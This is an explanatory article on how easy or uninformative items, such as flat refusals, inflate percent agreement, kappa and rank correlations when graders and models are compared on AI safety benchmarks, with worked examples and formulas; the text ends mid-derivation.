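# How easy and uninformative items inflate agreement statistics on safety benchmarks

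## What is being compared, and which items are uninformative

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks (the items) that evaluators give to AI models to see how often the models behave harmfully. A human rater, a trained classifier, or a language model judges each response. Evaluators support their scores with agreement statistics, which measure how often two graders reach the same verdict, how similar two rankings of models are, or how often two models respond the same way. All of these statistics depend on which items and responses are included. Many responses are easy cases, which any competent grader would label the same way. With enough of them, overall agreement can be high regardless of how often graders agree on the contested cases, where competent graders can differ.

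Suppose two graders label 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe. Nine hundred are flat refusals, and both graders label them all safe. The other hundred are contested, such as partial answers or answers with a warning attached. Each grader labels these as if by tossing a coin, so 25 fall into each of the four possible combinations of labels.

| | Flat refusals | Contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders say safe | 900 | 25 | 925 |
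| Only grader A says harmful | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Only grader B says harmful | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Both graders say harmful | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Agreement | 100% | 50% | 95% |

The two graders agree on (925 + 25) / 1,000 responses, or 95%. Every harmful verdict comes from the 100 contested responses. Grader A calls 50 of these harmful, and grader B calls 25 of those 50 harmful and 25 safe. B splits the 50 that A calls safe the same way, so A's verdict on a contested response doesn't help predict B's. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.47 for all 1,000 responses and 0 for the contested ones alone.

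The 95% figure accurately describes how often these two graders agree on this mix of responses, and it would be a fair forecast for another batch with the same mix. But it gives an evaluator very little information about whether the graders can recognise harm that is not obvious.

### The table of models by items

Almost any benchmark run produces a table with one row per model and one column per item. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this table the response matrix. In red teaming, where evaluators attack a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful output, the columns are attack prompts and each entry is safe or unsafe.

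Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used a matrix of this kind from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard whose data Stanford hosts. Its rows are 81 models, and its columns are 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful behaviour. Two language-model judges had scored each response on a five-point rubric, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only where both gave the top score. Each pass therefore already depends on the judges agreeing, and any mistake they share affects everything computed from the table.

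Evaluators make three comparisons with such data. First, they compare two graders over cases to check the entries themselves. A case is one thing that both graders label, usually one model's response to one item. Second, they compare two rankings of models, after averaging each model's row into a score. The rankings may come from two benchmarks, or from a full benchmark and a shortened version of it. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison between full and shortened benchmarks to test its method of selecting items. Third, they compare two models over items by counting the items that both passed or both failed.

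The comparisons use very different amounts of data. The HarmBench matrix has 81 × 398 = 32,238 responses on which to compare graders and 398 items on which to compare two models, but a ranking of its rows has only 81 entries. In practice, graders are often compared on few responses too, because human labels are expensive.

### Four basic statistics

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two graders give the same label. If they match on 8 of 10 responses, percent agreement is 80%.

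Cohen's kappa (κ) starts from percent agreement, p_o, and subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement that would result if each grader assigned labels at random at that grader's own observed rates, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. With two labels, it is the product of the graders' harmful rates plus the product of their safe rates. For example, if two graders agree that four of ten responses are harmful and four are safe, and each grader alone calls one of the other two harmful, then the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.8. Each grader says "harmful" half the time, so p_e is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

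For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, six annotators labelled 30 model responses each, and a language-model judge labelled the same material. The judge agreed with the humans 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and pairs of humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). The judge's figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.54, and therefore a fairly even split between the two labels. Chance agreement is 0.905 in the table of 1,000 responses, which is why 95% agreement there gives a much lower kappa than the judge's 86.7% does here.

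Automated graders often agree less well with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that draw on retrieved documents, reports κ = 0.66 between the safety classifiers LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the other pairings of its automated safety judges. Agreement also varies with the kind of prompt. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 on harmful instructions, 0.68 on harmless control prompts, which ought to be easy, and 0.56 on tricky or ambiguous prompts. This is weak evidence that graders disagree more on contested cases, because kappa also depends on the balance of labels in each category.

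Rankings need different tools. Spearman's ρ compares the places that each model occupies in two orderings. When no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two places. Kendall's τ looks at pairs of models instead. It takes the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings (P), subtracts the number in opposite order (Q), and divides by the number of pairs. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Two models have moved by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the six pairs, five keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67. The two numbers describe the same swap, and neither is a percentage of anything a reader would naturally count.

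Ties complicate both. For ρ, tied models share the average of the places they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. For τ, the default in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, is a variant named tau-b, which equals the simple version when there are no ties. The SciPy documentation gives it as

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

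where T counts pairs that tie only in the first ranking and U counts pairs that tie only in the second. A pair that ties in both enters neither count.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's ρ and tau-b are equal when labels have only two values, so reporting them alongside kappa, as evaluators sometimes do, doesn't provide independent confirmation. In the ten-response example, all three correlations are 0.6. Kappa is also 0.6 because both graders call the same share of responses harmful, and it would be closer to zero if the shares differed. If one grader gives every case the same label on a criterion, the correlations are undefined, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that evaluators report the criterion as not applicable, with its counts. They also point out a limitation that matters for safety, which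 is that percent agreement, kappa and these correlations stay the same if one exchanges a grader's missed harms for an equal number of false alarms.

### Four kinds of uninformative material

People use "easy" and "uninformative" loosely for at least four different things, and each affects the comparisons in its own way.

Some responses, including the 900 refusals, get the same extreme score from both graders. Each one counts as a match, so they directly raise percent agreement. But ease of grading is a property of the response, and the item may still be excellent. If one model flatly refuses a request and another complies in full detail, both responses are easy to label and the item clearly separates the two models. Deleting items because they are easy to grade could therefore remove the best ones in the benchmark.

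**Items with the same outcome for every model** are constant columns in the response matrix. Suppose model X passes six of ten items, model Y passes four, and their outcomes match on four. Adding 90 items that every model passes raises their scores to 96% and 94%. Rankings built from these scores don't change, so ρ and τ don't change. But the gap between X and Y shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, and the agreement between their outcomes rises from 40% to 94%. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which proposes a way to choose grading criteria, sets the information in such items to zero.

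**Items that nearly all models pass or fail** separate only a few models from the rest. Of the 3,240 pairs among 81 models, an item that only one model fails separates 80, while an item that splits the models 40 to 41 separates 1,640. When most items are this lopsided, the benchmark is saturated, as Stewart and colleagues found for three of HELM Safety's four refusal datasets. The order near the top can then depend on a handful of prompts.

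Definitions of saturation differ in which models count. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines it for a whole benchmark. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the score gap between the best model and the k-th best, divided by the standard error of that gap. Values near 1 mean that the top models are statistically indistinguishable. A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) works item by item and counts an item as saturated once the three strongest reference models of a half-year period solve it at the first attempt. Weaker models may still fail that item, so it may still be useful for evaluating them.

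**Noisy items** have outcomes that vary for reasons unrelated to what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Hu and colleagues list ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and flawed scoring rules as causes, and they separate these from sound items that are too easy or too hard for the models tested. Noise tends to make two independently produced rankings differ more, whereas constant items don't change the rankings. Noise therefore lowers agreement, while the other kinds of items raise it or have no effect.

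Item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing, describes the differences among items with two parameters. The probability that a model of ability θ passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability θ at which a model passes half the time, and the discrimination a is how sharply the item separates models around that point. An item's information about θ is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of passing. With a = 1, this is 0.25 for a model with an even chance of passing and about 0.02 for one that passes 98% of the time. An item that nearly every model passes may therefore have a high a but a b that is too low for the current models, and it would be informative again with weaker models. A pure noise item has an a near zero, so it is uninformative for any set of models. Items with negative a are worse, because stronger models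 fail them more often than weaker ones. The information formula does not catch them because it squares a, so *CalibratedRubric* removes them with a separate check on the sign.

These kinds of items are harder to tell apart in real data than in the formula. Hu and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on six general benchmarks and fitted each item with a curve that could rise with model strength or stay flat, but not fall. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 61.93% of the curves were flat. A flat curve can mean that all the models succeed or all fail, but an item on which stronger models do worse also produces one, because the fit does not allow a decline. Which items look anomalous also depends on the models. Their check for items that break the expected order flagged 3.79% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the Qwen2.5 family, and 28.13%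 with a mixed group of models. It seems safer to call an item uninformative for a particular set of models than to label it uninformative permanently.

### Differences between models and the absolute level of safety

Everything so far concerns telling models apart, but a safety evaluator often wants to know what a particular model can do. Test theory calls the first kind of measurement norm-referenced, because it places a score relative to a population, and the second criterion-referenced, because it relates a score to what the test-taker can do. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) illustrates the difference with a score of 38 on a debugging test. On a norm-referenced reading, 38 is very low because developers average 400. On a criterion-referenced reading, it means that the person can open a debugger and do nothing more.

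An item that every model passes is useless for the norm-referenced reading but may be useful for the other. Suppose a model refuses 300 out of 300 direct requests for help with a poisoning. If every other model also refuses them all, the requests add nothing to a ranking. But if they are a random sample of such requests, zero failures in 300 puts the model's failure rate on them below about 1% with 95% confidence (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). Deleting the requests as uninformative would discard that evidence, and a score computed on the remaining items would make the model look less safe than it is on the original mix.

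*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that AI evaluation should move towards criterion-referenced evaluation because there is no stable population of AI systems to serve as a norm. An item's estimated difficulty also depends on such a population. The paper acknowledges that criterion-referenced evaluation requires a much better understanding of the property being measured. For the 300 refusals, that means showing that the requests resemble what a determined poisoner would type.

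## How easy cases change percent agreement and kappa

Adding flat refusals to a set of contested responses raises percent agreement by an amount that is easy to calculate. The effect on Cohen's kappa is less obvious. Kappa can rise a lot, rise a little, or fall, depending on which labels the easy cases carry and how often the graders make mistakes on them.

### Easy cases on which the graders never disagree

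Let w be the share of easy cases, and suppose that both graders always give an easy case the same label. On the contested cases, let each grader say "harmful" half the time, and let kappa be k. Chance agreement on the contested cases is then 0.5, so a kappa of k corresponds to percent agreement of (1 + k)/2. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives

agreement = w + (1 − w)(1 + k)/2

For kappa, it is easier to count disagreements. The formula κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) rearranges to

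κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

All the observed disagreement comes from the contested cases. It equals (1 − w)(1 − k)/2 regardless of how the easy cases are labeled, but the disagreement expected by chance depends on those labels.

Suppose first that half of the easy cases are plainly harmful, such as full compliance with a dangerous request, and half are plainly safe. Each grader still says "harmful" half the time overall, so the disagreement expected by chance stays at 0.5, and

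κ = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − k) = w + (1 − w)k

Now suppose that all the easy cases are refusals. Each grader's rate of harmful verdicts drops to (1 − w)/2. Chance disagreement is twice the product of that rate and the matching safe rate, (1 + w)/2, which comes to (1 − w)(1 + w)/2. The factor (1 − w) cancels, leaving

κ = 1 − (1 − k)/(1 + w) = (k + w)/(1 + w)

With nine easy cases in every ten (w = 0.9), the formulas give these values:

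| Kappa on the contested cases | Percent agreement | κ if easy cases split evenly | κ if all easy cases are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 96.5% | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The 0.47 in the top row is the kappa for the 1,000 responses in the earlier example. If half of the 900 refusals were full compliance instead, agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be 0.90. The 0.90 is correct for the whole set, because the graders can separate refusals from full compliance, and these make up most of the data. But it isn't evidence that the graders agree on partial answers, where they agree no more often than chance.

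Kappa adds no information to percent agreement when the easy cases split evenly, because chance agreement is then fixed at 0.5 and kappa equals twice the agreement minus one. Kappa is much more useful when the easy cases are all safe. In the table, raising k from 0 to 0.6 changes agreement by 3 percentage points and the one-sided kappa by 0.32. The source of the responses determines which version applies. A validation set that combines responses from well-guarded models and from models stripped of their safety training probably contains many obvious examples of both labels. Current commercial models' responses to blunt requests are probably close to the one-sided version.

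One-sided easy cases can raise kappa at most halfway from k to 1, because (k + w)/(1 + w) approaches (1 + k)/2 as w approaches 1. Graders who toss coins on contested cases have k = 0, so adding refusals can never raise their kappa above 0.5. Adding evenly split easy cases can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the contested cases being balanced. Let a be the number of cases that both graders call harmful, b and c the numbers that only the first or only the second calls harmful, and d the number that both call safe. Then

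κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Increasing d while holding the other three counts fixed never lowers kappa. As d grows, kappa approaches 2a/(2a + b + c), the share of all harmful verdicts that the other grader matched. The common warning that lopsided labels depress kappa therefore doesn't apply when the imbalance comes from adding refusals that both graders label correctly.

An evaluator who knows w could in principle solve the formulas for k. For percent agreement, this gives k = 2(agreement − w)/(1 − w) − 1. But with w = 0.9, agreement of 94%, 95% or 96% gives a k of −0.2, 0 or 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in agreement becomes an error of 0.2 in k. The calculation also assumes that graders agree on every easy case, which they don't always do.

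### Slips on easy cases

A classifier may flag a refusal for repeating the dangerous words of the request, and a human rater may click the wrong button. Suppose all the easy cases are safe, each grader independently calls 2% of them harmful by mistake, and the graders do reasonably well on the contested cases, with k = 0.6.

| Share of easy cases (w) | κ without slips | Agreement with 2% slips | κ with 2% slips |
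|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 88.0% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 92.9% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 94.5% | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 95.3% | 0.44 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 95.8% | 0.26 |

In the table, percent agreement keeps rising as the share of easy cases grows. Kappa rises at first, peaks when a little over half the cases are easy, drops below its starting value when about 87% are easy, and then falls quickly. The graders are equally good in every row, and only the mix of cases changes.

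Suppose there are 10,000 responses at w = 0.98, so 9,800 are refusals and 200 are contested. Each grader wrongly flags 196 refusals, but because the mistakes are independent, both flag the same refusal only about four times. They therefore disagree on about 384 refusals, compared with 40 contested responses. Each grader also judges about 100 contested responses harmful, so roughly two in three of all "harmful" verdicts are mistakes on refusals. Kappa is low because when one grader says "harmful", the other usually doesn't. This gives no reason to think the graders are bad at contested cases, where kappa is still 0.6.

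High agreement combined with low kappa is known as the kappa paradox. Rao and Callison-Burch trace it to a 1990 discussion by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *Measuring agreement among several raters* uses a related name, the prevalence paradox, for kappa's tendency to be higher when graders use all the labels about equally often. Kappa can even be negative when all of the agreement falls on a single label, as in one of the worked scenarios in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. For instance, if two graders agree that 90 of 100 responses are safe, and each alone flags five of the other ten, they agree 90% of the time but κ is −0.05. Gwet (2008) responded to such results by proposing the coefficient AC1, one of several alternatives to kappa, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*.

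A recent annotation project outside AI safety shows how few cases can determine κ. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, had two trained annotators read 50 news articles and mark nine kinds of passage that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. One annotator found the Bandwagon Effect, in which a claim seems more convincing because it is popular, in three articles and the other found it in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles (90%), but expected chance agreement was 87%, so κ was only 0.23.

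We can reconstruct the full table from those totals. Both annotators marked one article, one of them alone marked two others, the other alone marked three, and neither marked the remaining 44. The κ of 0.23 therefore depends on six articles. If the annotators had agreed on two marked articles instead of one, with the same totals, κ would have been 0.54, and if they had agreed on none, it would have been −0.07. Not all of the 44 unmarked articles were easy. A third annotator reviewed the labels, and the final version has the Bandwagon Effect in seven articles, so at least one of the 44 was changed to a positive.

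Fettach and De Bie attribute the low kappa to the category's rarity, which is only part of the explanation. A rare label makes kappa sensitive to a few disagreements, but kappa is low only if those disagreements occur. Declinism (idealising the past), with six articles, and the Identifiable Victim Effect, with seven, are about as rare in the final labels, yet their kappas are 0.56 and 0.62.

### Kappa as a measure of spread

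Real responses range from clear-cut to hopelessly ambiguous, so sorting them into easy and contested is a simplification. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) defines kappa in a way that covers the whole range. Let πᵢ be the chance that a grader labels case i harmful, which can be thought of as the share of a large pool of comparable graders who would do so. A flat refusal has a πᵢ near 0, full compliance has a πᵢ near 1, and a response that splits the pool evenly has a πᵢ of 0.5. The definition assumes that the two graders have the same πᵢ for each case, which makes them interchangeable, and that their errors on a given case are independent.

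On case i, the two graders disagree with probability 2πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). Write μ for the mean of πᵢ over all cases. Averaging the probability of disagreement gives 2μ(1 − μ) − 2Var(πᵢ), where Var is the variance. The disagreement expected by chance depends only on the mean, and is 2μ(1 − μ). Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

κ = Var(πᵢ) / (μ(1 − μ))

The denominator is the largest variance possible for that mean, which occurs when every πᵢ is 0 or 1. Kappa is therefore the actual variance as a fraction of the largest possible variance. It is high when most πᵢ values are close to 0 or 1, and low when they bunch together, either because the graders cannot tell the cases apart or because the cases really are alike. Kraemer makes the same point in clinical terms, writing that low reliability can come from an insensitive method of observation or from a lack of differences between patients.

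In the set of 1,000 responses, πᵢ is 0 for the 900 refusals and 0.5 for the 100 contested cases. Its mean is 0.05 and its variance is 0.0225, so kappa is again 0.0225/(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.47. Because πᵢ is the same for every contested case, kappa comes entirely from the difference between those cases and the refusals.

Kraemer also shows that, under this model, kappa equals the probability of a second harmful verdict after a first harmful verdict minus the probability of a harmful verdict after a safe one. Of the 1,000 responses, grader A rates 50 harmful, and grader B rates 25 of those harmful too (50%). B also rates 25 of the 950 responses that A rates safe as harmful (2.6%). The difference is 47 percentage points, the same as kappa. The second probability is small because so many of the responses are refusals, so A's verdict helps predict B's by indicating whether the response was a refusal.

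The model also gives an exact account of the prevalence paradox. Suppose that every case is truly harmful or truly safe, with a share h harmful. Graders have a sensitivity (the share of harmful cases they catch) and a specificity (the share of safe cases they pass). Then

κ = h(1 − h)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (μ(1 − μ))

Two graders who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 agree 90.5% of the time at any value of h. But their kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are harmful, 0.61 when 10% are, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. Kraemer works out the 5% case and notes that few medical diagnostic procedures do better than 0.95 on both measures, so a kappa conventionally considered poor might be close to the best achievable in that population. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for a range of graders and finds that the paradox becomes evident when more than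 60% of cases carry one label. For graders as accurate as Kraemer's, kappa is less than 0.01 lower at 60% than at an even split, and the loss becomes serious only when one label is much more common than the other.

Kraemer's example and the 1,000 responses both have a kappa between 0.44 and 0.48. Kraemer's graders each catch 95% of harmful cases, but their kappa is low because harm is rare. Common refusals raise kappa for the 1,000 responses, where neither grader has any measurable skill on the contested cases. An evaluator who saw only the two kappas could not tell which pair of graders to trust.

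Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, argues that this ambiguity is general. He plots the probability of a positive diagnosis against the severity of the case and considers how different curves affect kappa. One curve comes from Maxwell's 1977 model, which has the same mixture of easy and contested cases: certain positives, certain negatives, and doubtful cases that diagnosticians decide by tossing a coin. Another curve has only two levels, as in Kraemer's example. Many combinations of curves and case mixes produce the same kappa, so Uebersax concludes that one cannot infer the quality of the diagnostic procedure from kappa without knowing the curve.

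Concentrating the same number of mistakes in a small group of hard cases raises both percent agreement and κ, even though the graders are no more accurate. Suppose half of all cases are harmful and each grader gets 90% of cases right. If mistakes are equally likely on every case, the graders agree 82% of the time and κ is 0.64. If both graders always get the same 80% of cases right and guess at random on the rest, each is still right 90% of the time, but they agree 90% of the time and κ is 0.80.

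Pooling different kinds of prompt has a similar effect. For example, a benchmark might have two equally large categories and graders who ignore the responses. Each grader independently says "harmful" at random, 90% of the time in the first category and 10% of the time in the second. κ is 0 within each category but 0.64 for the pooled data, because the rate of "harmful" verdicts differs between the categories. Rao and Callison-Burch make a related point about scoring rubrics with several criteria, that a kappa computed on the pooled verdicts estimates a different quantity from the average of the kappas for each criterion.

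The assumption that graders err independently may not hold when they are language models. Two judges trained on similar data may both label a dangerous answer safe because it includes a perfunctory warning. This shared error counts as agreement and raises kappa in the same way as a correctly labelled refusal. The variance formula does not include the true label, so a πᵢ of 0 means only that all graders in the pool call the case safe, and they may all be wrong.

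Replacing Cohen's kappa with a closely related coefficient doesn't help with any of this. Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that, under Kraemer's model, four estimators, including Cohen's kappa and the older Scott's π, are equivalent in large samples.

### Correcting for chance and correcting for difficulty

Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, which is calculated from how often each grader uses each label, so it does not remove agreement that comes from easy items. For example, chance agreement is 0.5 both for 1,000 obvious responses, half harmful and half safe, and for 1,000 contested responses that each grader labels "harmful" half the time. Graders agree about refusals because they can recognise a refusal, so kappa rightly counts this as genuine agreement. But an evaluator who wants to know about performance on hard cases needs a correction for difficulty, which no formula based on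 label rates can supply.

Uebersax also questions kappa's correction for chance agreement, which is the level that would occur if graders decided entirely at random. He argues that once it is clear they don't, it is hard to say what the distance from that level means. Testing whether kappa differs from zero can show that graders are not merely guessing, but he considers this a minor concern compared with measuring how well they agree.

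The largest recent comparison of raw agreement and kappa uses general-purpose benchmarks rather than safety ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges from nine providers on deciding which of two responses was better, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts, every judge's raw agreement with the experts exceeded its kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 84.9% raw agreement. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, and 10.2 on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one.

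Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate, and they recommend kappa as the main figure. The conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench is questionable. The humans could choose the first response, the second, or a tie. Raw agreement excludes comparisons that the humans called ties, but kappa seems to include them, since the paper gives a chance level of about one third for three balanced labels. At that chance level, 85% agreement would correspond to a κ of about 0.78, but the paper gives about 0.48. Correcting for chance would then explain only 7 or 8 points of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from computing the two statistics on different sets of comparisons. A κ of 0.48 would fit agreement of about 65% over all comparisons, ties included.

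Their explanation of the differences between benchmarks also has a mistake in it. They attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement. Balance in fact lowers it. For two labels, chance agreement is at its minimum of 0.5 when both graders use the labels equally often, and it approaches 1 when both use one label nearly all the time. When both statistics cover the same cases, the gap between them is

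p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

For two balanced labels the last fraction is 1, so the gap equals the rate of disagreement. RewardBench comes close to this. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the reference label on 4.4% of pairs and had a gap of 5.9 points, while GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 16.9% and had a gap of 20.8 points. A wide gap on such a benchmark mostly means that the judge makes many mistakes, but it does not show whether they occur on hard or easy pairs.

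The prevalence problem is most extreme when the reference label never varies. This happened during the setup of RewardBench, because the standard loading program put every preferred response in the first position. Kappa was 0.000 for every judge, good or bad. When the reference label is constant, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the rate at which the judge gives that label. After Norman and colleagues randomised the positions, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. A safety grader tested only on responses that humans had labelled safe would also get a kappa of 0, even if it wrongly flagged only one response in 1,000.

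Correcting for chance also didn't make the judges' results comparable across benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.47, but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, at 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.49 on MT-Bench to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Across all 21 judges, kappa spanned a range of 0.14 on MT-Bench and 0.60 on JudgeBench. The benchmarks differ in the judging task as well as in difficulty, so these figures can't isolate the effect of easy cases. But they are evidence against treating a kappa from one set of cases as a fixed property of the judge.

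### One number with five names

The equality of Pearson's correlation, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b on binary labels, which Rao and Callison-Burch point out, also extends to the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With the counts a, b, c and d from above, all five are equal to

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is Pearson's correlation for two binary variables, and the same formula is called MCC in machine learning. Spearman's ρ, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, also equals phi when labels are binary. All safe cases share one average rank and all harmful cases share another, so converting labels to ranks only relabels the two values, which doesn't change Pearson's correlation.

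Kendall's τ-b also equals φ. Both graders put two cases in the same order only if they both call one harmful and the other safe, which is true of ad pairs. They put bc pairs in opposite order. The first grader gives different labels to the two cases in (a + b)(c + d) pairs, and the second does so in (a + c)(b + d) pairs. Dividing ad − bc by the square root of the product of these last two counts gives τ-b, and this is the formula for φ.

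Easy cases therefore affect all five coefficients in the same way. For the 1,000 responses, ad − bc is 22,500 and the denominator is 47,500, so each coefficient is 0.47. Kappa's numerator is twice ad − bc, but kappa also equals 0.47 because the two graders gave harmful verdicts at the same rate.

When the graders' rates differ, a positive kappa is lower than φ, and the gap between the two statistics can be informative. In the news study, one annotator marked Negativity Bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, with a κ of 0.47. These figures imply that the annotators agreed on 37 of 50 articles, and that the more lenient annotator marked every article that the stricter one did. φ is 0.55. The annotators ordered the articles consistently but used different thresholds, which matches Fettach and De Bie's interpretation. A safety team would probably handle such a disagreement by clarifying its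 definition of harm, but would need better graders if the disagreement were scattered.

Unequal rates can raise kappa when percent agreement is held fixed. If two graders agree on 80% of cases and each calls 20% harmful, κ is 0.38. If they still agree on 80%, but one calls 10% harmful and the other 30%, κ is 0.41, because they would agree less often by chance. This is compatible with the comparison with φ, which holds the whole table fixed.

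Pearson's correlation, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b are equal when graders choose between two labels. They generally differ when graders can also answer "cannot assess" or give a score from 1 to 5, and the way each handles tied scores then affects the result.

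## How tied scores raise rank correlation

Many safety graders give each response a score, such as harmfulness from 0 to 1, instead of a label. Evaluators can compare two graders by the correlation between their scores. Flat refusals get 0 from both graders, so they tie at the bottom of both rankings. These shared zeros can bring Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b close to 1 even when the graders' scores for the contested responses are unrelated.

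### Refusals that both graders score zero

Let w be the share of responses that both graders score 0. Suppose both graders score all other responses above 0, without ties, and their scores for these responses have a Spearman correlation of r and a Kendall correlation of t. The formulas below hold when the number of responses is large.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation between positions in the two orderings. Each position here is a fraction of the list, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The refusals tie across the bottom fraction w of the list, so each gets the average position, w/2. The contested responses spread evenly from w to 1, so their positions have a variance of (1 − w)²/12 and a mean of (1 + w)/2, which is 1/2 above the refusals' mean for any w.

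The covariance between the two graders' positions has two parts. The gap between refusals and contested responses contributes w(1 − w) × (1/2)², or w(1 − w)/4. The contested responses contribute their own covariance, r(1 − w)²/12, multiplied by their share, 1 − w. The refusals add nothing more because their positions don't vary. The variance of each grader's positions is the same sum with r = 1. Dividing the covariance by the variance and cancelling the common factor (1 − w)/12 gives

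ρ = [3w + r(1 − w)²] / [3w + (1 − w)²]

For Kendall's τ-b, it is easier to count pairs of responses. A share w² of all pairs consists of two refusals, and these pairs tie for both graders. A share 2w(1 − w) consists of a refusal and a contested response, and both graders always put these in the same order. The remaining (1 − w)² consists of two contested responses, where pairs in the same order exceed pairs in opposite order by t(1 − w)². Each grader leaves 1 − w² of the pairs untied, which equals (1 − w)(1 + w). The factor (1 − w) cancels again, so

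τ-b = [2w + t(1 − w)] / (1 + w)

| Share of refusals (w) | ρ if r = 0 | ρ if r = 0.5 | τ-b if t = 0 | τ-b if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

At w = 0.8, 64% of all pairs contain two refusals, 32% contain one refusal and one contested response, and only 4% contain two contested responses. τ-b excludes the pairs with two refusals, so eight of every nine remaining pairs measure only whether both graders can tell a refusal from an answer. Because both can, τ-b is 0.89 even if they order the contested responses at random.

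Spearman's ρ is even less sensitive to the contested responses. If the graders rank them in exactly opposite order (r = −1), ρ is still 0.97 at w = 0.8. An evaluator would need to estimate ρ to the third decimal place to learn anything about how the graders handle partial answers.

Statisticians call such data zero-inflated, meaning that zeros are more common than the rest of the distribution would suggest. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) corrects an earlier formula for ρ and applies the results to insurance and weather data. The paper doesn't divide ρ by the variance of the positions, so its highest possible value is 1 − w³ when both graders give the same share of zeros. At w = 0.8 the maximum is 0.488, and graders who order the contested responses at random reach 0.48. Dividing by the maximum gives the formula for ρ above. *Kendall's tau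 estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) separates τ into a part at zero and a part away from zero.

### Contested responses that also score zero

Both formulas assume that neither grader gives a contested response a 0. In practice, a grader may decide that a vague partial answer does no harm at all. Let each grader independently give 0 to a share s of the contested responses, and let their other scores be unrelated. The share of zeros from each grader rises to p = w + (1 − w)s, and

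ρ = 3w(1 − w)(1 − s)² / (1 − p³)

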